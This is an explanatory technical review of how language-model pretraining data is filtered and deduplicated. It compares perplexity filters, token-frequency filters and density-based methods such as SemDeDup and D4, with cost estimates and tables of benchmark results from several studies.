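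For neural models, a rule of thumb is that scoring a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. Ankner and colleagues trained their reference model on 26 billion tokens and their larger final model, with 3 billion parameters, on about 60 billion. At a selection rate of 50%, they would have to score 120 billion tokens to keep 60 billion. The approximate costs are:

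| Task | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training the 125-million-parameter reference model | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Scoring 120 billion tokens with it | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Training the final model | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| Scoring the same tokens with a 52-billion-parameter model | 1.2 × 10²² |

Using the small reference model adds about 5% to the cost of the final run. Using the large one would cost more than ten times as much as the final run, even if somebody else had already trained it. The large model makes economic sense only if developers reuse the scores for many runs or train a much larger final model.

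With smaller runs, the overhead weighs more. Seo and colleagues spent 216 GPU hours on filtering a corpus of about 6 billion tokens by perplexity, of which 160 went into training the reference model and 56 into scoring. (A GPU hour is one graphics processor working for one hour.)

### A substitute based on token frequencies

Seo and colleagues propose a filter that needs no language model. They first count how often each token occurs in the corpus and divide by the total, which gives each token x a frequency p(x). For each document they then compute two numbers:

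- μ, the mean of log p(x) over the document's tokens
- σ, the standard deviation of p(x) over the same tokens

They find the medians of μ and σ over the corpus and discard the documents furthest from each median, removing as many by μ as by σ, until the selection is the size they want.

The idea comes from linguistics. Grammatical words such as "the" and "is" are very frequent, content words, which carry the subject matter, are much rarer, and well-formed sentences mix the two in fairly steady proportions. Suppose every grammatical word has a frequency of 0.05 and every content word has a frequency of 0.0001. A document with equal numbers of both has a μ of about −2.65 (using base-10 logarithms) and a σ of about 0.025. A list of only content words has a μ of −4, a page of only grammatical words has a μ of −1.3, and both have a σ of 0. If the mixed document is typical of the corpus, the other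 two are outliers in both μ and σ.

Neither number depends on token order, so shuffling the words of a good article wouldn't change its scores. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that nonsense with a normal balance of words can pass their filter.

The frequencies depend on the corpus, so the same document can be an outlier in one corpus and normal in another. When Seo and colleagues added Chinese text amounting to 1% of an English corpus, a filter on μ that flagged the most extreme 10% flagged nearly all of the Chinese. Once the Chinese text exceeded 20% of the size of the English, the filter flagged only about a tenth of it, as random selection would. They see this as an advantage because a model can't learn a language from a few scattered pages, but a developer who wants to keep a small amount of a minority language would see it as a fault.

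The filter took 0.25 hours on the 6-billion-token corpus when Seo and colleagues estimated the frequencies from a tenth of the data. Filtering by perplexity took 216 GPU-hours, with eight GPUs running for 27 hours. They describe the filter as over 1,000 times faster, but 216 divided by 0.25 is 864, and that ratio compares GPU-hours with elapsed time, apparently on 40 processors. In elapsed time, the filter was about 108 times faster. The gap would also be much smaller against an n-gram perplexity filter, which they didn't test. They report that models trained on their selection did better on average than models trained on a perplexity-based one.

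### The derivation of the substitute

Seo and colleagues present μ and σ as approximations to the two parts of perplexity, but their derivation has two errors. The first is in their printed formula for perplexity, which raises the product of the token probabilities to the power 1/N instead of −1/N. For the earlier four-token text with a perplexity of 4, the printed formula gives 1/4. This error reverses the ranking of texts, but a filter that cuts equal shares from both ends still removes the same texts.

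The other error matters more. Write c for the tokens before xᵢ. Bayes' theorem gives

p(xᵢ | c) = p(c | xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / p(c)

Seo and colleagues drop p(c) and write that the left side is proportional to p(c | xᵢ) · p(xᵢ). This is valid for comparing possible next tokens after one fixed context, because p(c) is the same for all of them. But perplexity adds up terms from many positions, each with its own context, so p(c) varies from term to term and between documents. Its contribution is also large, at 1,500 bits for a context of 500 tokens with a loss of 3 bits per token.

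If p(c) stays in, the loss of a document d with N tokens splits exactly into two parts:

L(d) = −μ − (1/N) · Σ log( p(xᵢ | c) / p(xᵢ) )

The first part depends only on how common the tokens are, and μ measures it exactly. The second part is the average amount by which context makes each token easier to predict. If "York" makes up 1 in 8,192 tokens, predicting it from its frequency alone gives a loss of 13 bits. If a model gives it a probability of one half after "New", the loss is 1 bit, so context reduces the loss by 12 bits.

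The second part also explains why the two filters treat repetition differently. Repetition increases the saving from context, which lowers perplexity, but repeating a whole document any number of times doesn't change μ or σ.

The algebra does not connect σ to the saving from context. Seo and colleagues call the two "weakly aligned", and their argument for this assumes a language with only two types of word in a fixed ratio. Comparing the selections directly gives stronger evidence for the approximation. When they took the most extreme 10% of documents by μ and by perplexity, nearly half of the perplexity outliers were also outliers by μ, compared with the 10% expected by chance. The overlap for σ was smaller.

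## Does filtering by perplexity give better models?

In most published tests on web text, keeping only documents within a well-chosen perplexity range has modestly improved the trained model, by about 0.3 to 2.4 points on a scale where 0 means guessing and 100 means a perfect score. Not every kind of task improved, and on one heavily curated pool the filter made models slightly worse.

### Three scores compared by test perplexity

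Marion and colleagues took 7.6 billion tokens from a May 2022 snapshot of Common Crawl, after filters had removed repetitive pages, toxic text and pages full of special characters. They kept 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of this pool, from the bottom, middle or top of a ranking, and trained a new 124-million-parameter model on each selection. Each model trained on 33 billion tokens, equivalent to 4.4 passes over the full pool or 44 passes over a 10% selection. They then measured each model's perplexity on 266 million held-out tokens from the same snapshot.

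Besides perplexity, they tried two costlier scores. EL2N, short for error L2-norm, comes from image classification. At each position the reference model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary, while a perfect prediction would put 1 on the actual next token and 0 on everything else. EL2N is the distance between these two lists of numbers, averaged over the T positions in a sequence:

EL2N = (1/T) · Σ ‖ŷₜ − yₜ‖₂

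Here ŷₜ is the model's list of probabilities at position t, and yₜ is the ideal list, with 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and puts the other 0.5 on a single wrong token, the distance is √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71. If it spreads the other 0.5 thinly over thousands of tokens, the distance is close to 0.5. The loss is 1 bit in both cases, but EL2N is higher when the error is concentrated on fewer tokens.

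The memorisation score needs a reference model that has already trained on the sequence. The model takes the first 32 tokens and generates the next 32, always choosing the most probable token. The score is the share of generated tokens that match the original sequence, so 8 matches give 0.25.

The best perplexity filter ranked text with the 52-billion-parameter reference model and kept the middle 50%, which lowered test perplexity by 0.97% compared with training on the full pool. Keeping the middle 30% lowered it by 0.80%, and keeping the lowest-perplexity text gave the worst results. EL2N also worked best when Marion and colleagues kept the middle of the ranking, and the memorisation score worked best when they kept the least memorised text, so the easiest text was the least useful under all three scores. But EL2N and memorisation, which take more compute than perplexity, didn't beat the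 full pool and did about as well as random selection. Averaging EL2N over ten reference models didn't help.

A 0.97% improvement in perplexity is small, about 0.014 bits per token. The improvement reached 1.5% with final models of 1.5 billion parameters. In those larger runs, random selection sometimes beat the full pool too, although deleting text at random can't raise its quality. The perplexity filter beat random selection at every selection rate, which is better evidence that the filter helps than its small margin over the full pool.

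### Small reference models and downstream tasks

Ankner and colleagues judged their models mainly by 33 question-answering tasks instead of test perplexity. They rescaled the accuracy on each task to remove the effect of guessing:

aₙ = (a − r) / (1 − r)

Here a is the model's accuracy and r is the accuracy expected from guessing. A model that gets 40% on four-choice questions scores (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.20, or 20 points. They averaged the tasks within five categories, then averaged the categories, and ran each experiment twice. The unfiltered models trained on as many tokens as the filtered ones. In the main experiments the pool was large enough that no text had to repeat, so the unfiltered runs amount to training on a random selection of the same size.

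They used two pools. The Pile combines 22 sources, including legal texts, scientific papers and code, and only 16% of it comes from general web pages. Dolma draws 81% of its text from Common Crawl. With final models of 1 billion parameters and a selection rate of 50%, the three bands gave these average scores:

| Band kept | The Pile | Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 13.73 | 13.84 |
| Low perplexity | 9.56 | 12.96 |
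| Medium perplexity | 13.50 | 15.35 |
| High perplexity | 15.62 | 14.52 |

The medium-perplexity band, which was best on Dolma, left the Pile model slightly below the unfiltered one. The selection rate mattered less than the band. Keeping the 25%, 50% or 75% of the Pile with the highest perplexity gave scores of 15.74, 15.62 and 14.28, and keeping the same shares from the middle of Dolma's perplexity range gave 14.85, 15.35 and 14.82. All six models beat the unfiltered model for their dataset.

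Ankner and colleagues chose the perplexity band and selection rate using the same tasks they report, which biases the 1-billion-parameter results upward. The 3-billion-parameter models are a fairer test because they use settings chosen in the smaller runs. The table gives their scores without and with the filter.

| Task type | The Pile, high band | Change | Dolma, medium band | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
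| World knowledge | 21.82 → 25.80 | +3.98 | 23.56 → 24.19 | +0.63 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 13.09 → 16.24 | +3.15 | 14.29 → 16.48 | +2.19 |
| Language understanding | 39.08 → 43.32 | +4.24 | 39.57 → 41.80 | +2.23 |
| Symbolic problem solving | 4.88 → 2.91 | −1.97 | 4.40 → 3.30 | −1.10 |
| Reading comprehension | 14.28 → 15.07 | +0.79 | 14.20 → 13.19 | −1.01 |
| Average | 18.63 → 20.67 | +2.04 | 19.20 → 19.79 | +0.59 |

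Scores on symbolic problem solving, which covers arithmetic, logic and algorithms, were already low and fell by 40% on the Pile and 25% on Dolma. One likely cause is that the filter removed much of the code and scientific text. At 1 billion parameters, scores fell by less than 0.2 points, so a developer who tested only the smaller models would hardly have noticed. Someone building a model for mathematics or programming would have done better without the filter on either pool, even though filtering raised the average score.

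Filtering also saved training time. On the Pile, the 3-billion-parameter model trained on filtered data reached the unfiltered model's final score in 31% fewer steps, a speedup of 1.45 times. On Dolma it needed 12% fewer steps, a speedup of 1.14 times. The reference model adds about 5% to the compute, so the net saving on Dolma is closer to 7%. The 1-billion-parameter models needed 22–24% fewer steps, but the same reference model adds about 16% to the compute for those shorter runs.

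Most of these models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal because an earlier study found that it gives the best model for a fixed amount of computation. Developers often train small models for longer than this, because small models take less computation to run than large ones. When Ankner and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on five times as many tokens, the gain stayed about the same on the Pile, at 1.74 points compared with 1.89, and fell from 1.51 to 0.84 on Dolma. They had expected better data to help more in these longer runs. It is unclear whether the gain would vanish with still more training.

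They also shrank the pools until the models had to reuse text. Since the filter discards half the pool, a filtered run makes twice as many passes over the rest. The filter still helped when the unfiltered run made two passes and the filtered run made four, but not beyond that. Earlier work had found that unfiltered text loses most of its value after about four passes, and the limit was the same for filtered text.

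### When test perplexity and task scores disagree

The filters of Ankner and colleagues worsened perplexity on held-out text, the measure that Marion and colleagues used, but improved average task scores. For the 1-billion-parameter models on the Pile, perplexity rose from 7.83 to 8.51 and the average task score rose from 13.73 to 15.62. On Dolma, perplexity rose from 13.53 to 14.33 and the task score rose from 13.84 to 15.35.

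This can happen because the held-out text is a sample of the unfiltered pool, so it includes text that the filter removes. For example, if the pool is half cookie notices and half articles, a model trained on the whole pool might have a loss of 1 bit per token on the notices and 4 bits on the articles, for an average of 2.5 bits and a perplexity of about 5.7. A model trained only on the articles might improve to 3.8 bits on them but have a loss of 3 bits on the notices. Its average would be 3.4 bits and its perplexity about 10.6, even though it is better on the articles, which are the text that matters.

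Test perplexity on the original pool is therefore biased against filtering. Moore and Lewis avoided the problem by testing on the parliamentary text they wanted their model to predict. A general-purpose model has no single target text, so Ankner and colleagues recommend testing directly on tasks.

The bias makes Marion and colleagues' small improvement over the full pool somewhat more impressive, since their filtered models were tested on kinds of text they had seen less of. But it makes their comparisons between filters less reliable, because models trained on selections that resemble the pool tend to get lower test perplexity. The middle band may have beaten the top band partly because it keeps the most typical documents. On the Pile, Ankner and colleagues got their best task scores from the top band.

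The claim that larger reference models rank data better has the same weakness. The best model trained on data selected with the 52-billion-parameter reference had a test perplexity 2.2% lower than the best one selected with the 124-million-parameter reference. The first model beat training on the full pool by only about 1%, so the second must have been about 1% worse than training on the full pool. But Ankner and colleagues got better task scores with a reference model nearly the same size as the smaller one, even though test perplexity rose by 6–9%, so a small reference model can be useful even when it looks useless by test perplexity.

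That study didn't test a larger reference model, so its result doesn't show whether size matters. Marion and colleagues' reference models with 6 billion parameters or more had also trained on much larger web datasets than their 124-million-parameter one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The safest reading is that a small reference model is good enough to beat no filter. Neither study measured how much a larger one would improve task performance. The finding that low-perplexity text is the worst to keep is better supported, since it holds on both measures.

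Marion and colleagues ran one test on tasks, in which they fine-tuned some of their models (trained them further on labelled examples) for six classification tasks from the GLUE benchmark. In their results table, the highest score on each of the six tasks belongs to a model trained on data selected with EL2N, although in the text they credit memorisation or perplexity with four of them. Yet EL2N did no better than random selection on test perplexity.

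These results only weakly support EL2N. Each winning model is the best of four trained at different selection rates, and on two of the tasks every model scored close to chance. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the EL2N models scored 67.0, 62.4, 68.6 and 65.3 as the selection rate fell from 70% to 10%. These jumps look more like noise than an effect of the rate. The repeated runs covered only fine-tuning, so they don't show how much the results would change with a new pre-training run.

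A compromise is to measure the trained model's perplexity on text from outside the pool. Kim and Baek (2024), in *Measuring Sample Importance in Data Pruning for Language Models*, trained models with 125 million parameters on about 3 billion tokens of C4 and dropped the text with the lowest perplexity. Dropping 40% of the corpus this way lowered perplexity on a collection of news sentences from 90.2 to 84.2, whereas dropping a random 40% raised it to 93.7. On Wikipedia articles, the filter improved on the full corpus only when it dropped 10% or 20%. It did better than random selection at every rate on both test sets. However, perplexity on the news sentences was 99.9 after a random cut of 30% and 93.7 after a random cut of 40%, so differences of several points can arise by chance.

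Kim and Baek got better results still by adding the average rarity of a document's words to the loss as a second term. This helps keep documents with many rare words; the idea is that technical terms expand a model's knowledge. Seo and colleagues' token-frequency filter discards such documents in extreme cases. Both papers report an improvement over plain perplexity, so it's unclear whether rare words should count for or against a document.

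### Later tests on web text and code

Seo and colleagues compared their filter with several others on 6.3 billion tokens of Dolma. They kept half of the pool with each filter and then trained the models for about 6 billion tokens. They evaluated the models on 20 tasks, most of them from the suite Ankner and colleagues used, and applied the same correction for guessing.

Two of the alternative filters, DSIR and FastText, select text that resembles a chosen reference corpus. DSIR compares the probability of a document's words and word pairs in the reference corpus with their probability in the pool. FastText is a small, fast classifier trained to distinguish the reference corpus from ordinary web text.

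| Filter | Average, 137M model | Average, 1.5B model | Symbolic problem solving, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random half) | 4.96 | 5.78 | 13.22 |
| fastText | 5.39 | 7.09 | 11.93 |
| DSIR | 5.60 | 7.56 | 12.67 |
| Perplexity, middle band | 5.26 | 8.22 | 7.91 |
| Token frequencies | 6.65 | 9.20 | 11.13 |

The perplexity filter beat fastText and DSIR with the larger model but lost to both with the smaller one. It again hurt symbolic problem solving the most. Nearly all of the drop at 1.5 billion parameters came from two tests. The score for completing bracket sequences fell from 13.0 to 0.6, and the score for algorithm questions fell from 37.1 to 25.2.

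In a separate experiment, Seo and colleagues filtered a corpus of mostly code. The perplexity filter raised the larger model's bracket score from 12.3 to 20.6 and its average over six symbolic tests from 9.5 to 11.2. The smaller model's average fell from 10.2 to 9.8. This suggests a perplexity filter can pick reasonable code when everything in the pool is code. It probably discards code from a pool of mostly web pages because code is unusual there.

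Filtering by perplexity also removed more exam questions than random selection did. Seo and colleagues mixed questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, into Dolma and measured how many each selection method kept. The middle half of the data by perplexity contained 29% of the questions, compared with 50% for a random half and 63% for the data kept by their own filter. Their models were too small to evaluate on the test, so the effect on exam scores is unknown.

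The averages in the table depend heavily on COPA, a small test with 100 two-choice questions about cause and effect. The paper's table of individual tasks repeats another test's scores under COPA, but the category averages imply that the larger model got 45 questions right without a filter and 58 with the perplexity filter. Guessing would get about 50 right. If COPA had shown no difference, the filter's average gain would have been about 0.7 points instead of 2.4.

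Seo and colleagues give no error bars for these results, but another of their experiments gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. When they counted token frequencies with three different tokenizers, their filter's average score ranged from 8.1 to 9.4. This range is wider than the filter's 1-point lead over perplexity. However, the filter also stayed ahead in longer runs and with a 3-billion-parameter model, which is some evidence that the lead is real.

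In *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection*, Xing, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested a more direct measure of usefulness. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of code. They then computed a sample's influence score by giving the model one training step on it and measuring how far the loss fell on a set of programming problems. Training further on high-influence samples improved the model's results on practical coding tasks.

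The samples favoured by perplexity filters differed greatly from those with high influence, which suggests that perplexity filters miss a lot of useful code. But this difference doesn't measure how much worse a perplexity-filtered model would be, and influence scores have an advantage because they use problems like those in the final tests. Xing and colleagues also found that different programming tasks benefit from different samples, so no single ranking, by perplexity or anything else, could be the best for all of them.

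Influence scores take much more compute than perplexity, since each one requires a training step and an evaluation. Xing and colleagues tried to reduce the compute by having a smaller model predict the scores, but the predictions were poor and led to worse selections. Perplexity is more practical because a small reference model is enough to produce a useful ranking.

### Pools that developers have already curated

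*DataComp-LM*, a 2024 project for comparing ways of building training sets, tested many filters on web text. According to Seo and colleagues, perplexity filtering did better there than Ask-LLM, a classifier built on embeddings, ranking pages by web links, and removing texts with nearly the same meaning. It performed about as well as fastText and another score based on a model's predictions. However, the project's own dataset, DCLM-Baseline, uses a fastText classifier whose positive examples come from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and a collection of instructions with answers.

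Two years later, both kinds of filter failed on a more selective pool. In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) used ClimbMix, a 400-billion-token corpus. NVIDIA had built it by grouping Common Crawl documents into clusters, scoring them with reference models and adjusting each cluster's share. Meng and colleagues kept 2.6% of the documents and trained models of five sizes, with three runs each. Their perplexity filter used a ready-made 0.5-billion-parameter reference model and kept documents from the middle band, as Ankner and colleagues' results on Dolma suggest.

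The table compares perplexity filtering with random selection. Bits per byte is the loss on held-out ClimbMix text divided by the text's length in bytes, so lower is better. CORE is an average over 22 tasks, corrected for guessing and given here in points.

| Model size | Bits per byte, random | Bits per byte, perplexity | CORE, random | CORE, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.948 | 0.961 | 10.4 | 9.3 |
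| 286M | 0.848 | 0.864 | 14.0 | 14.5 |
| 537M | 0.781 | 0.798 | 20.5 | 19.3 |
| 897M | 0.735 | 0.755 | 23.6 | 22.8 |
| 1.3B | 0.706 | 0.727 | 26.1 | 25.4 |

The filter raised the loss at every size, and the gap grew from 1.3% to 3.0%. These gaps are far larger than the differences between runs, but the loss was measured on held-out text from the same pool, which penalises any filter. The CORE scores are stronger evidence, and the filter lowered them at four of the five sizes. Most of those drops are about one point, not much more than the variation between runs. These results show at most that the filter brought no benefit on this pool. Filtering with the DCLM classifier, which Meng and colleagues adapted to ClimbMix, gave an even higher loss at every size and a lower CORE score than random selection at four of the five.

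The low selection rate may also have hurt the perplexity filter. If Meng and colleagues took exactly the middle 2.6% of the ranking, they kept documents from about the 48.7th to the 51.3rd percentile, which all had nearly the same perplexity. Ankner and colleagues never kept less than 25%.

*AutoData* had language models write selection programs, test them on a small model and improve them. Nearly all of the 600 programs that Meng and colleagues analysed used perplexity, but none used only one feature. The program that lowered the loss most picks a third of the documents at random to preserve coverage. For the rest, it rewards low perplexity mainly when a document's wording is also varied, which keeps repetitive pages from scoring well. It barely beat random selection at 125 million parameters, lowering the loss from 0.948 to 0.947 bits per byte, and had no advantage at 1.3 billion parameters.

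### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement disappears when we compare only results from one pool and one setting. Ankner et al. and Seo et al. both kept the middle half of Dolma, and together they tried five combinations of model size and training length.

| Study | Final model | Training tokens | Gain in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | 137M | 6 billion | 0.30 |
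| Seo and colleagues | 1.5B | 6 billion | 2.44 |
| Ankner and colleagues | 1B | 26 billion | 1.51 |
| Ankner and colleagues | 1B | 130 billion | 0.84 |
| Ankner and colleagues | 3B | about 60 billion | 0.59 |

Excluding the smallest model, the gain shrinks as training computation grows. But the two studies used different sets of tasks, and much of the 2.44-point gain comes from COPA. On the Pile, the gain showed no such decline. It was 1.89 points for the 1-billion-parameter model, 1.74 for the same model with five times the training, and 2.04 for the 3-billion-parameter model.

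The mix of sources may explain that difference. Choosing high-perplexity text from the Pile nearly doubles the share of web pages, and many of the 33 tasks test general knowledge and everyday language. Part of the gain may therefore come from changing the balance of sources rather than finding better documents within each source. Dolma is already mostly web pages, so a filter can't improve it as much in this way.

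Earlier cleaning matters for a similar reason. All of these pools had been filtered to some extent, but the filters applied to Common Crawl and Dolma mainly removed obvious junk, duplicates and toxic text, whereas ClimbMix's developers used model-based scores to choose what to keep. The extremes of ClimbMix's perplexity ranking probably contain less junk, so removing them discards more good text.

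Ankner and colleagues ran each experiment only twice, and Meng and colleagues three times, so the smaller differences could be noise. In *AutoData*, the CORE scores of three runs of the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on random data had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, even though CORE averages 22 tasks. The 0.59-point gain on Dolma is about that size, while the gain of about 2 points on the Pile is well above it.

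Developers can't yet predict the right perplexity band for a new pool from its composition, so they have to find it by experiment. They can use smaller models for this, since Ankner and colleagues found that a band chosen with 1-billion-parameter models still helped at 3 billion. Using much smaller models is riskier. Meng and colleagues chose the programs from *AutoData* with a 125-million-parameter model, and the programs' advantage in loss was gone at 1.3 billion.

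## How do density estimates remove duplicates and balance topics?

A perplexity filter scores each document separately, so the thousandth advertisement for the same shoe can score as well as the first. The density around a document's embedding depends on the other documents in the pool, so developers use it to remove documents that repeat each other and to give rare topics a larger share of the training data.

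### Adding up similarities

The simplest density score for a document y compares its embedding with that of every document x in the pool and adds up the similarities:

score(y) = Σ k(x, y)

The function k, known as a kernel, equals 1 when two embeddings are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. A document with 40 near-copies and nothing else nearby scores about 41, counting itself, while a document unlike all others scores about 1.

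A setting called the bandwidth controls how fast k falls with distance. If the bandwidth is very narrow, each document's score counts only that document and its exact copies, so nearly every score is 1. If it is very wide, each score counts the whole pool, so the scores are again nearly equal. Useful bandwidths lie in between. A fairly narrow one detects copies of the same cookie notice, and a wider one detects whole topics, such as recipes.

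C4 has 364 million documents and therefore about 6.6 × 10¹⁶ pairs, too many to compare. Sachdeva and colleagues estimate the sum by hashing instead:

1. Choose 1,000 random hash functions. Each assigns every embedding to one of 20,000 buckets, so that close embeddings often share a bucket and distant ones seldom do.
2. Go through the pool once and count the documents in each bucket.
3. Go through it again, look up the counts for each document's 1,000 buckets, and average them.

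The kernel here is the probability that two documents share a bucket, so the average count estimates the kernel sum. The 20 million counters use only 80 megabytes of memory.

### Sampling in inverse proportion to density

Sachdeva and colleagues then select documents with probability proportional to 1/score. If one region of the embedding space holds ten times as many documents as another, each document in the denser region is a tenth as likely to be selected, so the sample contains equal numbers from both. They prove that the sample spreads evenly over the embedding space if the pool is large enough and the density estimates are accurate.

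Suppose a developer wants to select 90 documents from a pool of 1,000. The pool forms three tight, widely separated clusters, so k is about 1 for two documents in the same cluster and 0 for two documents in different clusters.

| Cluster | Documents | Score of each | Chance of selection | Expected in sample | Expected in a random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 800 | 3.75% | 30 | 72 |
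| B | 150 | 150 | 20% | 30 | 13.5 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 60% | 30 | 4.5 |

Cluster C rises from 5% of the pool to a third of the sample. This gives the model a much better chance to learn a rare topic if the cluster consists of notes on repairing old radios, but if it consists of garbled keyword lists, a third of the training data is now junk. The density score is the same in both cases, so the developer needs another check on quality.

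The balancing weakens as the selection rate rises. A sample of 300 would need 100 documents from each cluster, but C has only 50.

Sampling also works better than a simple cut-off. Keeping the 90 documents with the lowest density would take all of C, 40 from B and none from A, while keeping the 90 with the highest density would take only from A. Sachdeva and colleagues tried both kinds of cut-off and found that both lost coverage and performed poorly.

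### Exact copies and near-copies

Most developers first remove copies by comparing the text. Exact copies are easy to find. For near-copies, they usually use MinHash, which estimates the Jaccard similarity of two documents, meaning the number of short word sequences found in both divided by the number found in either. If two cookie notices share 90 sequences and each has 10 others, their similarity is 90/110, or 82%.

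The software applies a random hash function to every sequence in a document and stores only the smallest result. The probability that two documents have the same smallest result equals their Jaccard similarity. The software repeats this with many hash functions, divides the results into groups, and flags two documents as duplicates if all their values match in at least one group. With 14 groups of 8 values, it flags about 92% of pairs with 80% similarity, since 1 − (1 − 0.8⁸)¹⁴ ≈ 0.92, and about 5% of pairs with 50% similarity.

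The software then links the flagged pairs into clusters and keeps one document from each. *SoftDedup* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) points out some weaknesses of this method. If A matches B and B matches C, all three end up in one cluster, even if A and C don't match, and the choice of which to keep ignores the differences between them. Any threshold also turns a continuous degree of similarity into a yes or no.

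Removing near-copies usually improves the trained model, but the gain varies by language. *FineWeb2* trained models on 350 billion tokens of text in each of several languages, before and after using MinHash to remove near-copies. Models improved in most languages, by amounts that had no clear relation to how much text the language has. Even the languages with little or no improvement gained from a later step that repeats documents during training based on how often they were duplicated, so the number of copies can be useful information as well as a sign of waste.

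*SEDD* (2025) notes that near-copies also inflate test scores when they appear in both the training and test sets.

### SemDeDup

Two documents can have the same content and few word sequences in common. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, therefore compare embeddings:

1. Compute an embedding for every item with a ready-made model.
2. Divide the embeddings into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each item to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats.
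3. Within each cluster, compute the cosine similarity of every pair, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.
4. Treat a pair as duplicates if its similarity is at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small number.
5. From each group of duplicates, keep the item least similar to the cluster centre and delete the rest.

This amounts to a density estimate with an all-or-nothing kernel, which counts a neighbour fully if its similarity is above the threshold and ignores it otherwise. Comparing images only within clusters reduces the number of comparisons from about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ to 4.6 × 10¹² for 440 million images and 50,000 clusters, but it misses duplicates that fall into different clusters.

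The images came from LAION, a collection of captioned web images. Half of them had a duplicate at ε = 0.03. One cluster held about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag, and another about 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon. Abbas and colleagues trained CLIP, a model that matches images to text, on the full set and on a deduplicated half. Training on the smaller set took half as many steps. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, fell from 68.7% to 68.3%, and average accuracy on 24 tasks rose from 54.1% to 54.6%. Removing images at random hurt accuracy much more. Deduplication took about 1% of the computation of the full training run.

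Which duplicate was kept hardly affected ImageNet accuracy. With 40% of the images kept, accuracy was 66.9% when the duplicate kept was either the furthest from the centre or chosen at random, and 66.7% when it was the closest.

The gains on text were smaller than on images. On C4, SemDeDup found passages that were identical except for a name or place, and with a larger ε it also removed differently worded advertisements for Nike shoes. Small language models trained for several passes over the reduced corpus needed 10–15% less computation to reach the perplexity of a model trained on the full corpus. Abbas and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to C4 having fewer duplicates, because its creators had already removed repeated passages.

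Developers now use the method at scale. NVIDIA removed about 30% of its training video this way for the *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), keeping the highest-resolution copy from each set of duplicates.

The evidence is less favourable for web text. *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025) reports that models trained on a semantically deduplicated version of FineWeb, a large English web corpus, performed worse than models trained on FineWeb itself. One possible reason is that related but different documents have embeddings similar enough to be marked as duplicates. *CuraWeb* (2026) found false positives even among pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.90, and replaced the fixed threshold with a weighted vote.

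The results may also depend on the size of the trained model. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that two documents with the same meaning push a model's weights in increasingly similar directions as the model becomes more capable. Larger models also train on larger corpora, which contain more such pairs. Tests on small models may therefore understate the value of removing such duplicates.

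### Prototype pruning and D4

Prototype pruning, which Sorscher and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2022, also starts with k-means clusters. It deletes the items closest to a cluster centre, on the theory that a model with plenty of data learns more from unusual examples than from typical ones. Unlike SemDeDup, it can delete a typical article that has no duplicate.

Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023), in *D4*, noticed a problem when they applied it to web pages. Pages made from one template form very dense groups, and k-means wastes many of its centres on them. The distance to the nearest centre then reflects templates instead of topics. Their remedy has three steps:

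1. Run SemDeDup and keep 75% of the documents.
2. Cluster the remaining documents again.
3. Delete the documents closest to the new centres until the selection has the desired size.

Skipping the second clustering made the results significantly worse.

In their largest test of D4, the researchers used it to choose a quarter of a pool that MinHash had already deduplicated. They trained a model with 6.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of this selection. The model needed about 20% fewer steps to reach the perplexity of one trained on random documents, and its final average accuracy on 16 tasks was about 2% higher. The shorter training would save about 4,300 GPU hours, but computing the embeddings took 888, so the net saving was about 16% of the run's GPU hours. The researchers estimate larger savings for larger models.

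As with perplexity filters, selecting data with D4 worsened perplexity on held-out web text. Tirumala and colleagues traced this to test pages that closely resembled training pages. Models trained without the selection predicted these test pages easily, but D4 had removed many of the similar training pages. For their main comparisons, they therefore used text from other sources and a collection of instructions with answers.

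They also tested whether a good selection is worth repeating by training 1.3-billion-parameter models on 40 billion tokens, either all new or 20 billion seen twice.

| Training text | Passes | Perplexity, non-web text | Perplexity, instructions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 40 billion tokens | 1 | 16.27 | 14.19 |
| Random, 20 billion tokens | 2 | 16.39 | 14.37 |
| D4, 20 billion tokens | 2 | 16.10 | 13.85 |

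Two passes over the D4 selection beat one pass over twice as much randomly selected text. The differences are small, but they are several times larger than the standard errors across three runs.

D4 doesn't always improve on SemDeDup alone. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), a paper on a language model for manufacturing text, applied D4 to a corpus already deduplicated with SemDeDup and found no further gain in the first 12,500 training steps.

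### Giving common text less weight

He and colleagues keep every document and change how often the model sees it. They call this soft deduplication. They train a 4-gram model on the pool and compute the commonness of each document, which is the geometric mean of its token probabilities:

p(x) = ( Π P(wᵢ | wᵢ₋₃, wᵢ₋₂, wᵢ₋₁) )^(1/N)

Next they sort the documents by commonness and divide them into segments, 20 in the main experiments. Segment k gets the sampling weight

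Wₖ = C · (1/pₖ)ᵀ

Here pₖ is the commonness at the segment's boundary, T controls how much the weights differ, and C makes the weights add up to 1. In the main experiments, the largest weight was about ten times the smallest.

Commonness is 1 divided by perplexity, so each weight is proportional to perplexity raised to the power T. If T = 1, a segment with a perplexity of 50 gets five times the weight of one with a perplexity of 10. If T = 1.43, it gets about ten times the weight. Soft deduplication is therefore a gradual version of a filter that favours text with high perplexity under a model trained on the pool. Like that filter, it favours gibberish. It also gives a document made of stock phrases a low weight, even if no other document resembles it.

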